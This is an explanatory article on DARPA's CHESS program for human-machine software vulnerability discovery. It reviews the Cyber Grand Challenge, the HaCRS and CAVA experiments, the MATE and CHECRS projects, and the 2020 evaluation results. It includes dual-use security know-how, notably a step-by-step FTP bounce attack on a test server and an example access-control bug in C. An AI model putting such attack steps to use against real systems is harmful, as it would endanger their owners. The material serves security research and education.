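# DARPA's CHESS program: finding software vulnerabilities with people and machines after the Cyber Grand Challenge

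## What the Cyber Grand Challenge left unsolved, and the case for adding people

Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) was a research program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced it in April 2018, planned 42 months of work in three phases, and now lists it as complete. It aimed to have people and automated tools work together to find security flaws, quickly enough and in large enough programs to help protect the commercial and open-source software that the US military depends on. Little of what CHESS found in such software is public, partly because DARPA's *Controlled Unclassified Information Guide* (2018) required contractors to restrict access to any result that identified a vulnerability in commercial, government or open-source software.

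A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. People look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, or in binaries, the compiled form that a computer runs. Binaries are harder to analyze because compilation usually discards the names and comments that help a reader understand what the code is for.

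Much of the automated hunting relies on two techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other misbehavior. Testing each input takes little computation, but random changes will almost never produce, for example, the one eight-letter command that gives access to the rest of a program. Symbolic execution can find such a command. The tool works through the program with unknowns in place of inputs, collects the conditions an input must meet to reach a chosen point, and has a solver compute an input that meets them. But the paths and conditions multiply as programs grow.

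A cyber reasoning system combines such tools into a program that automatically finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities in other programs. To prove a vulnerability, it creates a proof of vulnerability (PoV), a program that interacts with the target and produces an effect showing that the vulnerability is real.

### The machines-only contest

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Without human help, seven cyber reasoning systems had to find and patch flaws in programs they had never seen, and exploit the same flaws in their opponents' copies. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reported that Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million even though it crashed more than halfway through. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second. Mechanical Phish, built by Shellphish, a hacking team from the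 University of California, Santa Barbara, came third. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the contest, claimed "clear proof of principle" for defense at machine speed.

The principle held under easy conditions. DARPA had commissioned the target programs for the contest, and they ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system with seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system), where Linux has hundreds. The programs themselves could be intricate, and included games, web servers and design software. Even so, the machines managed to exploit only 20 of 82, according to Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017), in *Rise of the HaCRS*, a paper from the laboratory behind Mechanical Phish. (Elsewhere in the paper the total is 87.)

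Mayhem then entered the Capture the Flag contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention that opened the next day, where it faced fourteen teams with human players. Walker told DARPA (2016) that any finish other than last would be shocking. Mayhem came last, with 72,047 points against the winner's 113,555. But the team above it scored only 73,368, and LegitBS (2016), the organizers, noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

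Shellphish's own people played in the same contest and brought Mechanical Phish along, which no rule forbade. According to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders* (2018), watching them gave Dustin Fraze, later the program manager of CHESS, the idea for the program. DARPA was more interested in how the hackers and the machine divided the work than in the score. Shellphish finished tenth, and nobody knows where it would have finished without the machine.

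### DARPA's argument

The case for CHESS starts with a shortage of labor. *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2018), DARPA's announcement of the program, says that finding one vulnerability takes hundreds, if not thousands, of hours of largely manual work. Fraze added that few people anywhere have the skill to do it.

Automation relieves the shortage only in part, because it covers few kinds of flaw. The program page, DARPA's *CHESS*, gives two examples of what machines can handle alone: memory corruption, in which a program overwrites memory it should not change, and integer overflow, in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it. Fraze (2018) listed twelve classes of vulnerability in his slides for prospective bidders, *CHESS Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security*, and credited the Cyber Grand Challenge tools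 with three: memory corruption, arithmetic errors and information disclosure. The other nine included logic errors, access control errors, authentication issues and cryptographic issues.

DARPA's explanation for the other nine is that they depend on meaning and context. Writing past the end of a buffer is a mistake in any program, but whether a clerk's account should be able to open the payroll file depends on what the program is for, and nothing crashes when the wrong person opens it. CHESS used the term "information gap" for a fact of this sort, which automated analysis lacks and a person might supply.

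DARPA therefore wanted people to supply the missing facts. "Properly communicated, human insights can fill these information gaps," Fraze said in the announcement. DARPA's *Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) divided the human collaborators into expert hackers, novice hackers and non-hackers. The two less skilled groups matter because the shortage of experts would remain if only experts could fill the gaps.

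The plan also left open how to prove a semantic flaw, which is harder to demonstrate than a crash. When a prospective bidder asked about this, DARPA replied that the team building the test programs would write the specifications, in collaboration with the other teams, after the program began.

### Non-experts and a stuck fuzzer

The best evidence in Fraze's slides that non-experts can help at all is the *Rise of the HaCRS* (Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning System) experiment. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues added people to Mechanical Phish at the point where the machine tends to get stuck.

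Without human help, Mechanical Phish starts a fuzzer from a single input, the word "fuzz", and mutates it, building on the variants that reach new code. When progress stalls, a symbolic execution tool called Driller takes the inputs found so far and tries to solve for changes that would send the program down a branch it has not yet taken. This works for small changes in the program's path, but the solver may never finish. Earlier steps can also limit which branches are reachable later. For example, once the program has converted typed digits into a number, the path through that conversion constrains what the number can be. Driller also works branch by branch, without accounting for the program's purpose. A person playing a game can try to win, and winning may reach code that changing any single branch would not.

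In HaCRS the computer controlled the process, deciding when to ask people for help and whether their answers were useful. It gave each person a "tasklet" consisting of one program, a few sentences on its purpose, logs of earlier sessions and a terminal to type into, and instructed them to make the program do something new. The screen showed a score for newly reached code, messages in the program that had not yet been printed, and suggested inputs. A mock-up in the paper uses a version of rock-paper-scissors, with a bonus for getting the program to announce a win. People needed no knowledge of program analysis to take part. The fuzzer then mutated what they had typed, and HaCRS converted the results into readable text, as far as it could, to show the next person.

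Just over 300 workers took part on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They needed no background in computer science, and payments for the whole series of experiments came to about $2,000. Five computer science undergraduates also worked on a random sample of 23 programs. From the 250 binaries DARPA had produced for the Cyber Grand Challenge, the researchers chose the 85 that a person could converse with in text. That was sensible for the experiment, but it left out about two thirds of the collection, presumably the programs where people would have been least useful.

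| Configuration | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 0 | 47.19% |
| Non-experts and students | 1 | 47.19% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 42.87% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 44.91% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52.38% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53.45% |

Fuzzing plus symbolic execution, the combination Mechanical Phish already used, crashed 36 programs. The full system, which added people, crashed 56, a gain of 55%.

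In the top rows, the Mechanical Turk workers without a fuzzer reached more code than the fuzzer did but caused no crashes. The students caused one, by creating a variable with a blank name. This is probably because people use a program more or less as its author intended, which takes them deep into it without breaking it. A fuzzer causes crashes readily, but only in the code it can reach.

One of the programs stored song lyrics and refused certain words. Its depressing opening message prompted the workers to type words from the forbidden list, whereas symbolic execution produced gibberish that never triggered the filter. The two sets of inputs reached about the same amount of code, but an hour of fuzzing from the workers' inputs found the vulnerability, a buffer overflow, while an hour from the machine's inputs found nothing. A calculator program gave the same result. Given only a bare prompt,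 the workers worked out that it accepted equations and typed well-formed ones. The fuzzer then added a symbol they had missed, which crashed the program.

The pattern of gains also fits DARPA's argument. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had sorted the programs by hand according to whether a user could reason about what each program was meant to do. Mechanical Phish alone crashed 31 of the 75 programs where a user could, and the full system crashed 51. Each crashed five of the other ten, so all twenty extra crashes came from programs whose purpose a person could understand.

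Fraze's slides present this experiment as a rise in "vulnerability discovery accuracy" from 42% to 66%, for 335 hours of work by non-hackers. The percentages match the paper's counts of 36 and 56 programs out of 85. "Accuracy" overstates what they measure, which is how many programs crashed, without accounting for false alarms. The 335 hours do not come from the paper, which reports what the workers cost but not how long they spent. The number is plausible, since it would put their pay at about $6 an hour. It would also mean about 17 hours of unskilled work for each additional program crashed, far less than DARPA's hundreds or thousands of expert hours. But every one of these small programs was guaranteed to contain a vulnerability, and a crash still has to be turned into a PoV.

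A more serious limit is that HaCRS counted only crashes, so a flaw that lets the clerk into the payroll file would not have registered, even if a worker had stumbled on it. The slides reflect this by listing the same three classes of vulnerability for HaCRS as for the unaided machines. The experiment is good evidence that untrained people can help a machine find more of the flaws it could already recognize, but it has almost no bearing on whether they can help with the other nine classes, which were the larger part of what CHESS promised.

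### Diagrams of code

For those classes, the slides cite a different experiment. According to the slides, novice hackers worked for less than an hour with diagrams of source code and raised accuracy from 0% to 94% on cryptographic issues and access control errors. The diagrams were in Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for drawing how software is built and how it behaves. The slides give the source as *Automated Detection of Information Flow Vulnerabilities in UML State Charts* (Muntean, Rabbi and colleagues, 2015), from the Technical University of Munich, but that paper describes different work.

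Muntean and colleagues had written a small language for annotating programs with security rules, such as which data is confidential or which function call must follow which. Automatic checkers then looked for violations. One test case was a program that encrypts data through five calls in a fixed order. In ten minutes, one user drew it as a chart with a box for each call and noted on each box which calls should come before and after. Software turned the chart into C code, and a checker reported that a step was missing. The user had drawn the faulty path into the chart along with the correct one, so no one found the flaw by studying the diagram. The researchers did the same with two more programs, one with a password written into its code and one that performed network operations in the wrong order. The checkers found all three flaws, in programs of 24 to 34 lines.

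The 94% seems to come from another part of the paper, which involved no diagrams. The researchers added six annotations to copies of standard library files, marking, for instance, that one function returns confidential data and that another sends data out of the program. With these annotations, a checker found the flaws in 85 of 90 short test programs, or 94.4%. It missed the other five because the analysis engine could not process a particular C statement. The paper mentions no novices and reports no 0% baseline. Perhaps the zero refers to a checker without annotations, which would have nothing to check.

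Even on that reading the gain is doubtful. A year earlier, Muntean, Eckert and Ibing had reached the same 94.4% on 90 test programs of the same three kinds, using a fully automated tool with the facts about confidential data built in (*Context-Sensitive Detection of Information Exposure Bugs with Symbolic Execution*). All three kinds involved information leaks, a class that Fraze's slides already credited to machines.

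Six short statements written by people were enough for a checker to work through 90 programs, which is still a fair, if small, example of filling an information gap. But the same people had also built the checker, so the experiment is very weak evidence about novices.

### From recipe storage to a web browser

A table comparing approaches in Fraze's slides listed "small test corpora" as the software that the human-machine experiments could handle. CHESS was meant to handle a web browser, with a messaging app and a PDF parser as intermediate steps. On the slides' scale, complexity rises from about a thousand for the test corpora to a million for the browser. If the scale is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program's code, even a thousand is too high for the diagram experiment, because a program of 34 lines cannot contain that many paths.

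HaCRS is the better basis for extrapolation, but there are reasons to doubt that its results extend that far. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues pointed out that most of their programs did one thing, such as storing recipes, unlike a web browser. A few sentences are enough to explain to a worker what a recipe program is for. A browser has many parts with different purposes, and much of its input consists of scripts, fonts and images that no one types at a prompt. The prototype also did not support graphical programs.

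The comparison also depends on the fuzzer's starting input. The Mechanical Turk workers mainly contributed sensible input, and their fuzzer had started with the word "fuzz". Someone fuzzing a real browser can start with a large collection of real web pages, which would already contain much of what the workers added. Filling the remaining gaps would probably require someone who knows the code.

People and fuzzers had, however, already succeeded together on real software. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues cite the discovery of Stagefright, a vulnerability in Android's multimedia library. An expert analyst gave a fuzzer its starting inputs, fixed the flaws it found so that the next run could get past them, and repeated the cycle until it had exposed many serious vulnerabilities. In 2018 DARPA had examples of experts working with machines on large programs and of non-experts working with machines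 on small ones. Using non-experts on large programs was still unproven, and CHESS funded projects to try it, including CHECRS at UC Santa Barbara, a descendant of HaCRS whose intended targets included browsers and operating system kernels.

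## The human-machine loop and the teams that built it

DARPA designed CHESS as a loop in which a machine does most of the analysis and a person supplies facts the machine lacks. The agency invited proposals in five technical areas (TAs), and the first two made up the loop. TA1, human collaboration, covered all communication between the machine and people. TA2, vulnerability discovery, covered program analysis. The other three dealt with testing and integration.

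Fraze's slides show the loop as a diagram. On an imaginary payroll program, it would run like this:

1. TA2 software analyzes the program's source code or binary and finds a function that sends a salary record to whoever requests it.
2. Nothing in the code settles who should be able to see salaries, so the TA2 software marks this as an information gap.
3. TA1 software presents the gap to a person, leaving out code that has no bearing on it. An expert hacker might get a graph of the function's possible paths, a novice a simpler diagram, and a non-hacker a plain question about whether a clerk should be able to download a manager's salary.
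4. The person replies, for example by labeling part of the diagram.
5. TA1 software converts the reply into a rule that the analysis can use, such as "only managers may export salary records".
6. TA2 software resumes the analysis, finds that the function breaks the rule, and produces a PoV and a patch. The PoV logs in as a clerk and downloads a manager's record. The patch adds the missing check.

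In its answers to bidders, DARPA said a patch should fix the flaw completely without interfering with the program's normal behavior. Switching off exports for everyone would stop the clerk but interfere with that behavior.

Step 2 is probably the hardest. HaCRS could request help when its fuzzer stopped making progress, but a missing fact about who may see salaries does not slow the analysis down. The machine has to infer from the code alone that a fact may be missing. It will ask people too many questions if it flags every place where a program sends data, but it will miss the flaw if it flags too few.

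TA1 teams also had to study how expert hackers work. In DARPA's announcement, Fraze said the agency wanted to "convert the expertise of human hackers into automated analysis techniques" that more people could use. An expert might therefore help the program first as a research subject and later by answering questions generated by the machine.

According to the slides, strong TA1 proposals would not improve only experts' performance, and strong TA2 proposals would not rely mainly on fuzzing or cover only memory corruption and arithmetic errors. DARPA evidently did not want a bigger version of the Cyber Grand Challenge. The rule on fuzzing would also have counted against HaCRS, even though the same slides cited HaCRS as evidence for the program. DARPA also ruled out "diffing", which here meant comparing versions of a test program to find the planted flaws.

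An organization could win both TA1 and TA2, but it had to submit a separate proposal for each. DARPA accepted proposals that handled only some programming languages or kinds of flaw because it expected the teams' combined work to cover the rest. This let specialists take part, but the full loop then depended on joining tools from different teams.

### Origins, schedule and budget

CHESS began as Symbiotic Cyber Operations, which had a more openly military purpose. In February 2018, two months before the public announcement, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* described a system that would combine the automation of the Cyber Grand Challenge with Plan X, a program for planning and conducting cyber warfare. The system would rank possible actions and check them against the rules of engagement. A year later, under the new name, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*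 (2019) described a search for vulnerabilities instead, but still called the combination of people and machines critical to "U.S. operational cyber superiority". The public announcement had been about securing software. The same tools could serve both purposes, since a PoV can also be the start of an attack.

The 2019 document lists $7.5 million for CHESS in fiscal 2018 and $13.0 million in 2019, and requests $18.9 million for 2020. DARPA would not tell bidders the total. It planned one 18-month phase and two 12-month phases, and told bidders to assume a start on 1 November 2018, which implied an end in April 2022. A DARPA presentation posted in November 2022 (White House, 2022) still includes CHESS in the agency's portfolio, so the program may have run late. *Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), names William Martin as project lead,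 so Fraze had presumably handed the program over at some point.

DARPA expected to fund several teams in each of TA1 and TA2, but it does not seem to have published a complete list. The participants' pages and papers confirm that CHESS funded at least three projects, CHECRS, MATE and CAVA.

### CHECRS

CHECRS (Cognitive Human Enhancements for Cyber Reasoning Systems) came from people who had worked on Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Ruoyu "Fish" Wang and Yan Shoshitaishvili were graduate students in Santa Barbara when Shellphish entered. Both had since become assistant professors at Arizona State University (ASU), where Wang led CHECRS. ASU's *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool* puts the award at $11.7 million, of which ASU received $6.6 million. The partners were the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), the University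 of Iowa, North Carolina State University and EURECOM, a research institute in France.

In CHECRS, automation directs the work. The system does most of the finding and fixing of vulnerabilities, assigns people the tasks it does poorly, and continues with other tasks while it waits for their results. According to UCSB's summary of the proposal, it would draw on both experts and novices "on demand".

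HaCRS had already put the machine in charge, but CHECRS planned to use different helpers, including software developers and quality assurance specialists. They know much more about software than the average Mechanical Turk worker, though they are not security experts. This is a sensible response to the problem of scale, because there are many more such people than expert hackers, and someone who tests browsers for a living has a good idea of what a browser should and should not allow.

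CHECRS was also supposed to learn from the help it received. Shoshitaishvili wanted to observe how people got the machine unstuck and then reproduce that skill, either through machine learning or by writing an algorithm for it. He expected this to work. If it did, the machine would need less human help over time as it learned to handle each kind of problem alone.

The team divided its work by DARPA's technical areas. Shoshitaishvili led the TA1 work with North Carolina State and EURECOM, and Wang led the TA2 work with UCSB and Iowa. Tiffany Bao of ASU worked on how cyber reasoning systems plan their actions, which matters for deciding when a question is worth a person's time. Chitta Baral, also of ASU, studied how to represent the knowledge that passes between person and machine. The team wanted to analyze programs as complex as Google Chrome, and Alexandros Kapravelos of North Carolina State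 brought experience with browser security.

The article dates from the start of the project, so it describes what the team intended, not what CHECRS could do. At EURECOM, Yanick Fratantonio and Davide Balzarotti were to examine how experts and non-experts approach software. Both later took part in a study by Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), who measured how expert and beginner reverse engineers work out what a binary does without its source code. The overlap in people and subject suggests that the study may have come out of CHECRS, but does not establish that CHESS paid for it.

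### MATE

Galois, a software research company, developed MATE (Merged Analysis To prevent Exploits) with Harvard University and the security company Trail of Bits. Galois describes it as a cyber reasoning system for C and C++ programs. It needs the program's source code and looks for flaws specific to that application.

MATE stores the program as a code property graph, which combines the program's syntax (which expressions make up each statement), control flow (which statements can run after which), and dependencies (which values and decisions affect which others). A query can then search for a pattern that involves all three.

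Suppose the payroll program contains these two functions:

```c
void view_record(request *r) {
    if (is_manager(r->user))
        send_record(r->user, find_record(r->employee));
}

void export_record(request *r) {
    is_manager(r->user);
    send_record(r->user, find_record(r->employee));
}
```

Both functions check whether the user is a manager. The first sends the record only if the answer is yes, but the second ignores the answer, so any clerk can export anyone's salary. A C compiler will normally accept this code, and it runs without crashing.

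A query could select every call to `send_record` that sends a record the user chose and that can run regardless of what `is_manager` returns. The syntax shows that `find_record(r->employee)` supplies the record, and the dependencies trace `r->employee` back to the user's request. In `view_record`, the graph shows that sending the record depends on the result of `is_manager`. It has no such dependency in `export_record`, so the query returns only the call in `export_record`. Control flow alone would not reveal the problem, because `is_manager` runs before `send_record` in both functions.

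The person writing this query must already know that salary records are for managers only. MATE was meant to help people fill this information gap by proposing rules for them to correct. One of its methods was specification mining, which infers how a program should use a component from how it usually does. If 39 of the 40 functions that send salary records depend on a manager check, the tool could propose the check as a rule and prompt a person to say whether it applies to the remaining function. Someone who knows payroll but not C could probably answer. For example, that function might let employees download their own records, in which case the code is fine and the rule needs an exception. The method is weakest where the programmers forgot the check everywhere, because there is no pattern to mine and someone has to think of the rule unprompted.

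Galois noted that others had already used code property graphs to find access control errors, data misuse and logic errors. MATE was to add low-level details from the compiled binary and from running the program. The payroll program, for example, might store a user's role in memory directly after a fixed amount of space for the user's name. A name too long for that space could overwrite the role and turn a clerk into a manager. To recognize how serious this is, an analyst has to know both where the data is stored and what the role is for.

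Galois listed eight target classes of vulnerability, all among the twelve in Fraze's slides. The slides had not credited the Cyber Grand Challenge tools with six of these, including access control errors, authentication issues and logic errors. MATE would also generate PoVs, to spare people from sorting through large numbers of false alarms. It would generate patches to the source code too, and a patch that could not correct the program's behavior would halt the program before an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

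Galois has since released MATE as open-source software, so others can test these ideas. But Galois's description of the project is mostly in the future tense and gives no figures for the flaws MATE found or for how well inexperienced users answered its questions.

### CAVA

CHECRS and MATE were meant to get facts about programs from people, while CAVA (Cognitive Aid for Vulnerability Analysis) tried to determine what an analyst was paying attention to, how confident they were, and whether they were an expert or a novice. HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, worked on CAVA with Carnegie Mellon University and the Naval Information Warfare Center (NIWC) Pacific, a US Navy laboratory. HRL probably led the project, because Rajan Bhattacharyya, who presented it in *Cognitive Aid for Vulnerability Analysis (CAVA)*, works there, as do the first and last authors listed on its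 most detailed paper.

Secrecy was less of an obstacle for this kind of research because DARPA's guide for contractors exempted algorithms and data on human behavior in reverse engineering from its category of controlled technical information.

CAVA's researchers modified Ghidra, a reverse engineering tool from the US National Security Agency, to record what analysts did in it. They combined this record with eye tracking and measurements of brain activity. DARPA had ruled out invasive medical technology but allowed a cap of electrodes on the scalp.

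Marsh, Rego and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Internal Decision Making During Reverse Engineering Tasks*, tried to detect when an analyst decides that a piece of code matters or can be ignored. They built on Mantovani and colleagues' finding that experts quickly rule out large portions of a program. If software could detect those decisions, it might highlight the promising lines in yellow and gray out the rest, so the analyst would not have to remember each decision.

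Nine reverse engineers from HRL and the Navy laboratory worked on six problems from the CHESS challenge sets. For each problem, they looked for a vulnerability in a given section of code, which might not contain one. On average they solved 2.33 of the six.

The researchers first looked for the P300, a rise in the brain's electrical activity about 300 milliseconds after something rare, surprising or important. To learn what each person's P300 looked like, they played high and low tones and asked the person to press a key only at the high ones. Both kinds of tone produce a P300. The researchers then trained a separate neural network for each person to distinguish one-second recordings of these responses from recordings of the person sitting quietly. The networks were right 96% of the time. In the reverse engineering sessions, they detected a P300 in about 14% of seconds.

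A P300 does not by itself reveal whether the analyst has accepted or rejected a piece of code. For that, Marsh and colleagues used an engagement index, which compares the strength of brain activity in three frequency bands:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

The researchers took a P300 with high engagement as a sign that the analyst had found something relevant, and one with low engagement as a sign that the analyst had dismissed it.

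The 96% was for distinguishing a response to a tone from quiet rest, which is much easier than picking out a moment of recognition while someone reads, scrolls and thinks. The networks had no training examples of such moments, so they may have been responding to other activity that merely differs from rest.

About 16% of the detected P300s coincided with high engagement, but a random selection of seconds would probably have given a similar figure. The researchers had set the cutoff for high engagement at one standard deviation above each person's average in the first ten minutes, and about 16% of values in a normal distribution lie above such a cutoff. They thought the result fitted their theory because vulnerabilities are rare and analysts should reject far more code than they pursue.

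The eye tracker provides better evidence because it is independent of the brain recordings. Pupils were wider and steadier during the high-engagement P300s, which is consistent with greater alertness. Marsh and colleagues also looked at clicks followed by scrolling, which they considered a likely sign that an analyst had spotted a possible flaw and was looking for more information. This sequence occurred within two seconds after 2.84% of high-engagement P300s, compared with 0.22% of the others. The difference is large and statistically significant, but more than 97% of the supposed moments of interest were not followed by the clicking and scrolling meant to confirm them. Some of the difference could also come from preparing to click. The researchers had decided against asking people to press a button at each moment of recognition, partly because the movement would contaminate the signal.

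They acknowledged that without such reports they had no definite record of what anyone was thinking. So the experiment shows that the signals vary with alertness and behavior, but it is weak evidence that they reveal what an analyst has decided about a piece of code. These analysts failed on more than half of the problems, and if one had wrongly dismissed the vulnerable lines, graying them out would have made the mistake harder to notice, even if the system had read the analyst's decision perfectly.

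The project also tried to help novices directly. Kim, Fugate and colleagues (2024), in *CAVA*, modeled experts' strategies and used the model to give visual hints when a novice's attention and engagement dropped. In tests without hints, again with nine reverse engineers, they reported that it was feasible to distinguish novices from experts by physiological signals. They then tried the hints on one novice, which was enough to check that the equipment worked but not whether the hints helped. They had trouble recruiting reverse engineers, the same shortage that CHESS set out to relieve.

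The recording tools from NIWC Pacific's *CAVA* are public. Another laboratory with better access to reverse engineers could use the modified version of Ghidra, and the software for running experiments with it, to repeat the work on a larger group.

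## The 2020 test against professional hackers

In August 2020, six teams using the CHESS system and a control team of professional hackers searched the same fifteen programs for vulnerabilities. The control team proved flaws in eleven programs. Together, the six CHESS teams proved flaws in five, all of which were among the control team's eleven. The results come from Cromulence's *ACES Phase I* (2021), apparently the only detailed public account of a CHESS evaluation.

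### Testers and targets

TA1 and TA2 built the system, and DARPA's other three technical areas tested it. TA3, which DARPA called "Voice of the Offense", wrote programs with planted vulnerabilities. Cromulence, a company in Melbourne, Florida, did this work under the name ACES (Assorted Challenges for Evaluation and Separation). TA4, the control team, which Cromulence does not name, searched the same programs with the best existing tools. TA5 joined the research teams' tools into one platform, recruited people to work with it, and ran the evaluation.

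DARPA told bidders that an organization chosen for TA3, TA4 or TA5 could not work in any other area. This prevented the people who built the system from writing or grading the test.

Fraze's slides set these targets:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | As fast as the control team | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
| Accuracy with source code | 70% | 85% | 99% |
| Accuracy without source code | 50% | 75% | 99% |
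| Typical software | Messaging app | PDF parser | Web browser |
| Complexity | 10,000 | 150,000 | 1,000,000 |

By the end of the program, the CHESS system was supposed to take 24 minutes on a flaw that took the control team 40 hours. The slides do not define accuracy or give a unit for complexity, so it is hard to say whether CHESS met even the Phase 1 targets.

### The challenge sets

Cromulence wrote ten example programs for the research teams to practice on and fifteen evaluation programs that the teams did not see in advance. Each challenge set included a vulnerable version of the program, a patched version, and a "poller", a test that uses the program normally. A good patch stops the attack and still passes the poller's test. A proof of a planted flaw should work on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one.

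The CHESS teams and the control team received the vulnerable version and the poller but not the patched version, so they could not find the flaw by comparing the two versions. The poller gave them examples of sensible input for a fuzzer. In HaCRS, the Mechanical Turk workers had mainly contributed such examples, so non-hackers had less to add in this test.

Cromulence's programmers wrote the vulnerable and patched code in the same files. A tool then separated the two versions and deleted all the comments, which removed possible hints about the flaw but also explanations of what the code was for. In this respect, even the teams with source code had less information than they would with most real software.

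Cromulence placed a secret file, the "token", on the machine running each program so that teams could demonstrate flaws that cause no crash. A PoV could succeed by reading the token, whatever flaw gave it access. In the payroll program, the equivalent would be a secret number in a manager's record that a clerk has to retrieve. A PoV could also succeed by revealing other information that matters to people, leaking an address from the program's memory, or crashing the program in a way that showed control over what the processor would do next.

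Phase 1 covered five classes of weakness: memory corruption, information disclosure, access control errors, path traversal and injection. Path traversal means requesting a file outside the folder a program is supposed to serve. Injection means getting a program to treat data as instructions. Seven of the fifteen programs had planted memory corruption flaws, and each of the other four classes was planted in two programs.

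Six of the programs contained access control errors, path traversal or injection, which were among the vulnerability classes that CHESS was supposed to add. One of the six, a wiki called Kane, is a borderline case. The attacker gains administrator rights by copying one character too many into a fixed-size buffer, which overwrites a role number. Cromulence lists this as an access control error, but the cause is memory corruption.

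Cromulence also fuzzed its programs and fixed the flaws the fuzzer found, so that finding the remaining ones would require newer techniques. This made the test harder for machines than one would expect from the programs' size.

Most of the programs were not much more complex than those of the Cyber Grand Challenge. The programs that at least one team solved in that contest had an average cyclomatic complexity of about 430, and Cromulence set a minimum of 500 for the evaluation. Fourteen of the fifteen programs scored between 509 and 734. The other, a simple web browser called Quincy, scored 18,070.

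If the scale in the slides is cyclomatic complexity, fourteen programs had less than a tenth of the 10,000 planned for Phase 1. If the scale is lines of code, they probably still fell short, since a program that Cromulence measured at a complexity of about 500 had 2,558 lines.

The programs were more realistic in other ways. They ran on ordinary Linux instead of the stripped-down DECREE, and many used real protocols for the web, email, chat or file transfer. But each was written in C or C++, ran as a single process, and used only standard libraries, whereas a modern browser has many processes and a lot of third-party code.

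### A server that connects to itself

Remsen, one of the two access control challenges, is a file server that uses FTP, an old protocol for transferring files. Guests can store and download files, but only the administrator can open the admin directory. The administrator can log in only locally, from the machine that runs the server.

FTP lets a user tell the server where to send a file, and the destination does not have to be the user's own computer. The attack combines this feature with the rule about local users:

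1. The attacker downloads the server's password file and learns the administrator's password. It is no use yet, because Remsen refuses administrator logins from outside.
2. The attacker logs in as a guest and uploads a text file containing FTP commands to log in as the administrator and fetch the token.
3. The attacker asks for that file back but names Remsen itself as the destination.
4. Remsen connects to itself, receives the text and treats it as commands. The connection comes from the same machine, so it counts as local.
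5. The administrator login succeeds, and Remsen sends the token to the attacker.

Nothing crashes, and no memory is corrupted. An FTP server normally sends files where the user asks and carries out commands that arrive over a connection. Exposing the password file is a separate mistake, but the rule about local users should have limited the damage. The rule fails because it relies on local connections coming from trusted users, and Remsen will open one for a stranger.

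CHESS was meant to fill this kind of information gap. Someone with no hacking experience could probably say whether a request caused by an outsider should count as local. But the system would first have to generate that question, which requires detecting that a file transfer feature and a login rule affect each other.

Cromulence's official patch stops any connection from counting as local. It closes the hole, but presumably locks out the real administrator too.

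The control team solved Remsen from the binary alone, with one of its four proofs accepted. No CHESS team submitted a proof, although three of the six had the source code. The control team may have recognized the trick, because hackers have known versions of it, called the FTP bounce attack, since the 1990s.

### The scores

| | Control team | Six CHESS teams |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs submitted | 20 | 22 |
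| Proofs accepted | 14 | 12 |
| Accepted proofs of planted flaws | 9 | 6 |
| Programs with an accepted proof, of 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Patches accepted | 1 | 1 |

The totals for accepted proofs understate the gap between the two sides, because several CHESS teams could get credit for the same flaw. Eight of the CHESS teams' twelve accepted proofs were for one program, a web server called Channing. On the other fourteen programs, the CHESS teams had four proofs accepted and the control team had twelve.

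Whether CHESS met its accuracy targets depends on what accuracy means. If it is the share of submitted proofs that were accepted, the three teams with source code met their 70% target exactly, with seven of ten accepted, while the three teams without it missed their 50% target, with five of twelve (42%). If accuracy is the share of programs solved, each group solved three of the fifteen (20%), far below both targets.

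The share of programs is probably closer to what DARPA had in mind, since Fraze used "accuracy" that way when citing HaCRS in the slides. By that measure, the control team solved six of the eight programs it had in source code (75%) and five of the seven it had only as binaries (71%). The professionals would have missed the Phase 2 targets of 85% and 75%, even though these programs were much smaller than a PDF parser.

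### Flaws nobody planted

Eleven of the 26 accepted proofs, six from CHESS teams and five from the control team, exploited flaws that Cromulence had not planted. The best documented of these flaws are two mistakes in Channing's login check. Channing rejected a real user with a wrong password, but it let in anyone who gave a username that did not exist or whose login details were garbled in a certain way.

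The control team and two CHESS teams, one working only from the binary, found the flaw with nonexistent usernames. A CHESS team with source code found the flaw with garbled details, which the control team missed. This is the best result for CHESS in the evaluation. Both flaws are logic errors in authentication, which Fraze's slides had listed as beyond the Cyber Grand Challenge tools, and neither belonged to a class that Phase 1 required. Cromulence does not say whether the CHESS software or a person noticed them.

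The one CHESS patch Cromulence accepted was also for Channing. It fixed the flaw the team had proved, which was unrelated to the planted one. CHESS teams submitted patches for two other programs, but Cromulence accepted none of them. The control team submitted only one patch, for Quincy, and it was nearly identical to Cromulence's own.

### Familiar protocols and a large program

Six of the fifteen programs used HTTP, the protocol of the web. The control team solved all six, but only five of the other nine. The CHESS teams solved three of the six and two of the other nine. Cromulence attributes the pattern to familiarity with HTTP and to its use of text, which is easy to reason about.

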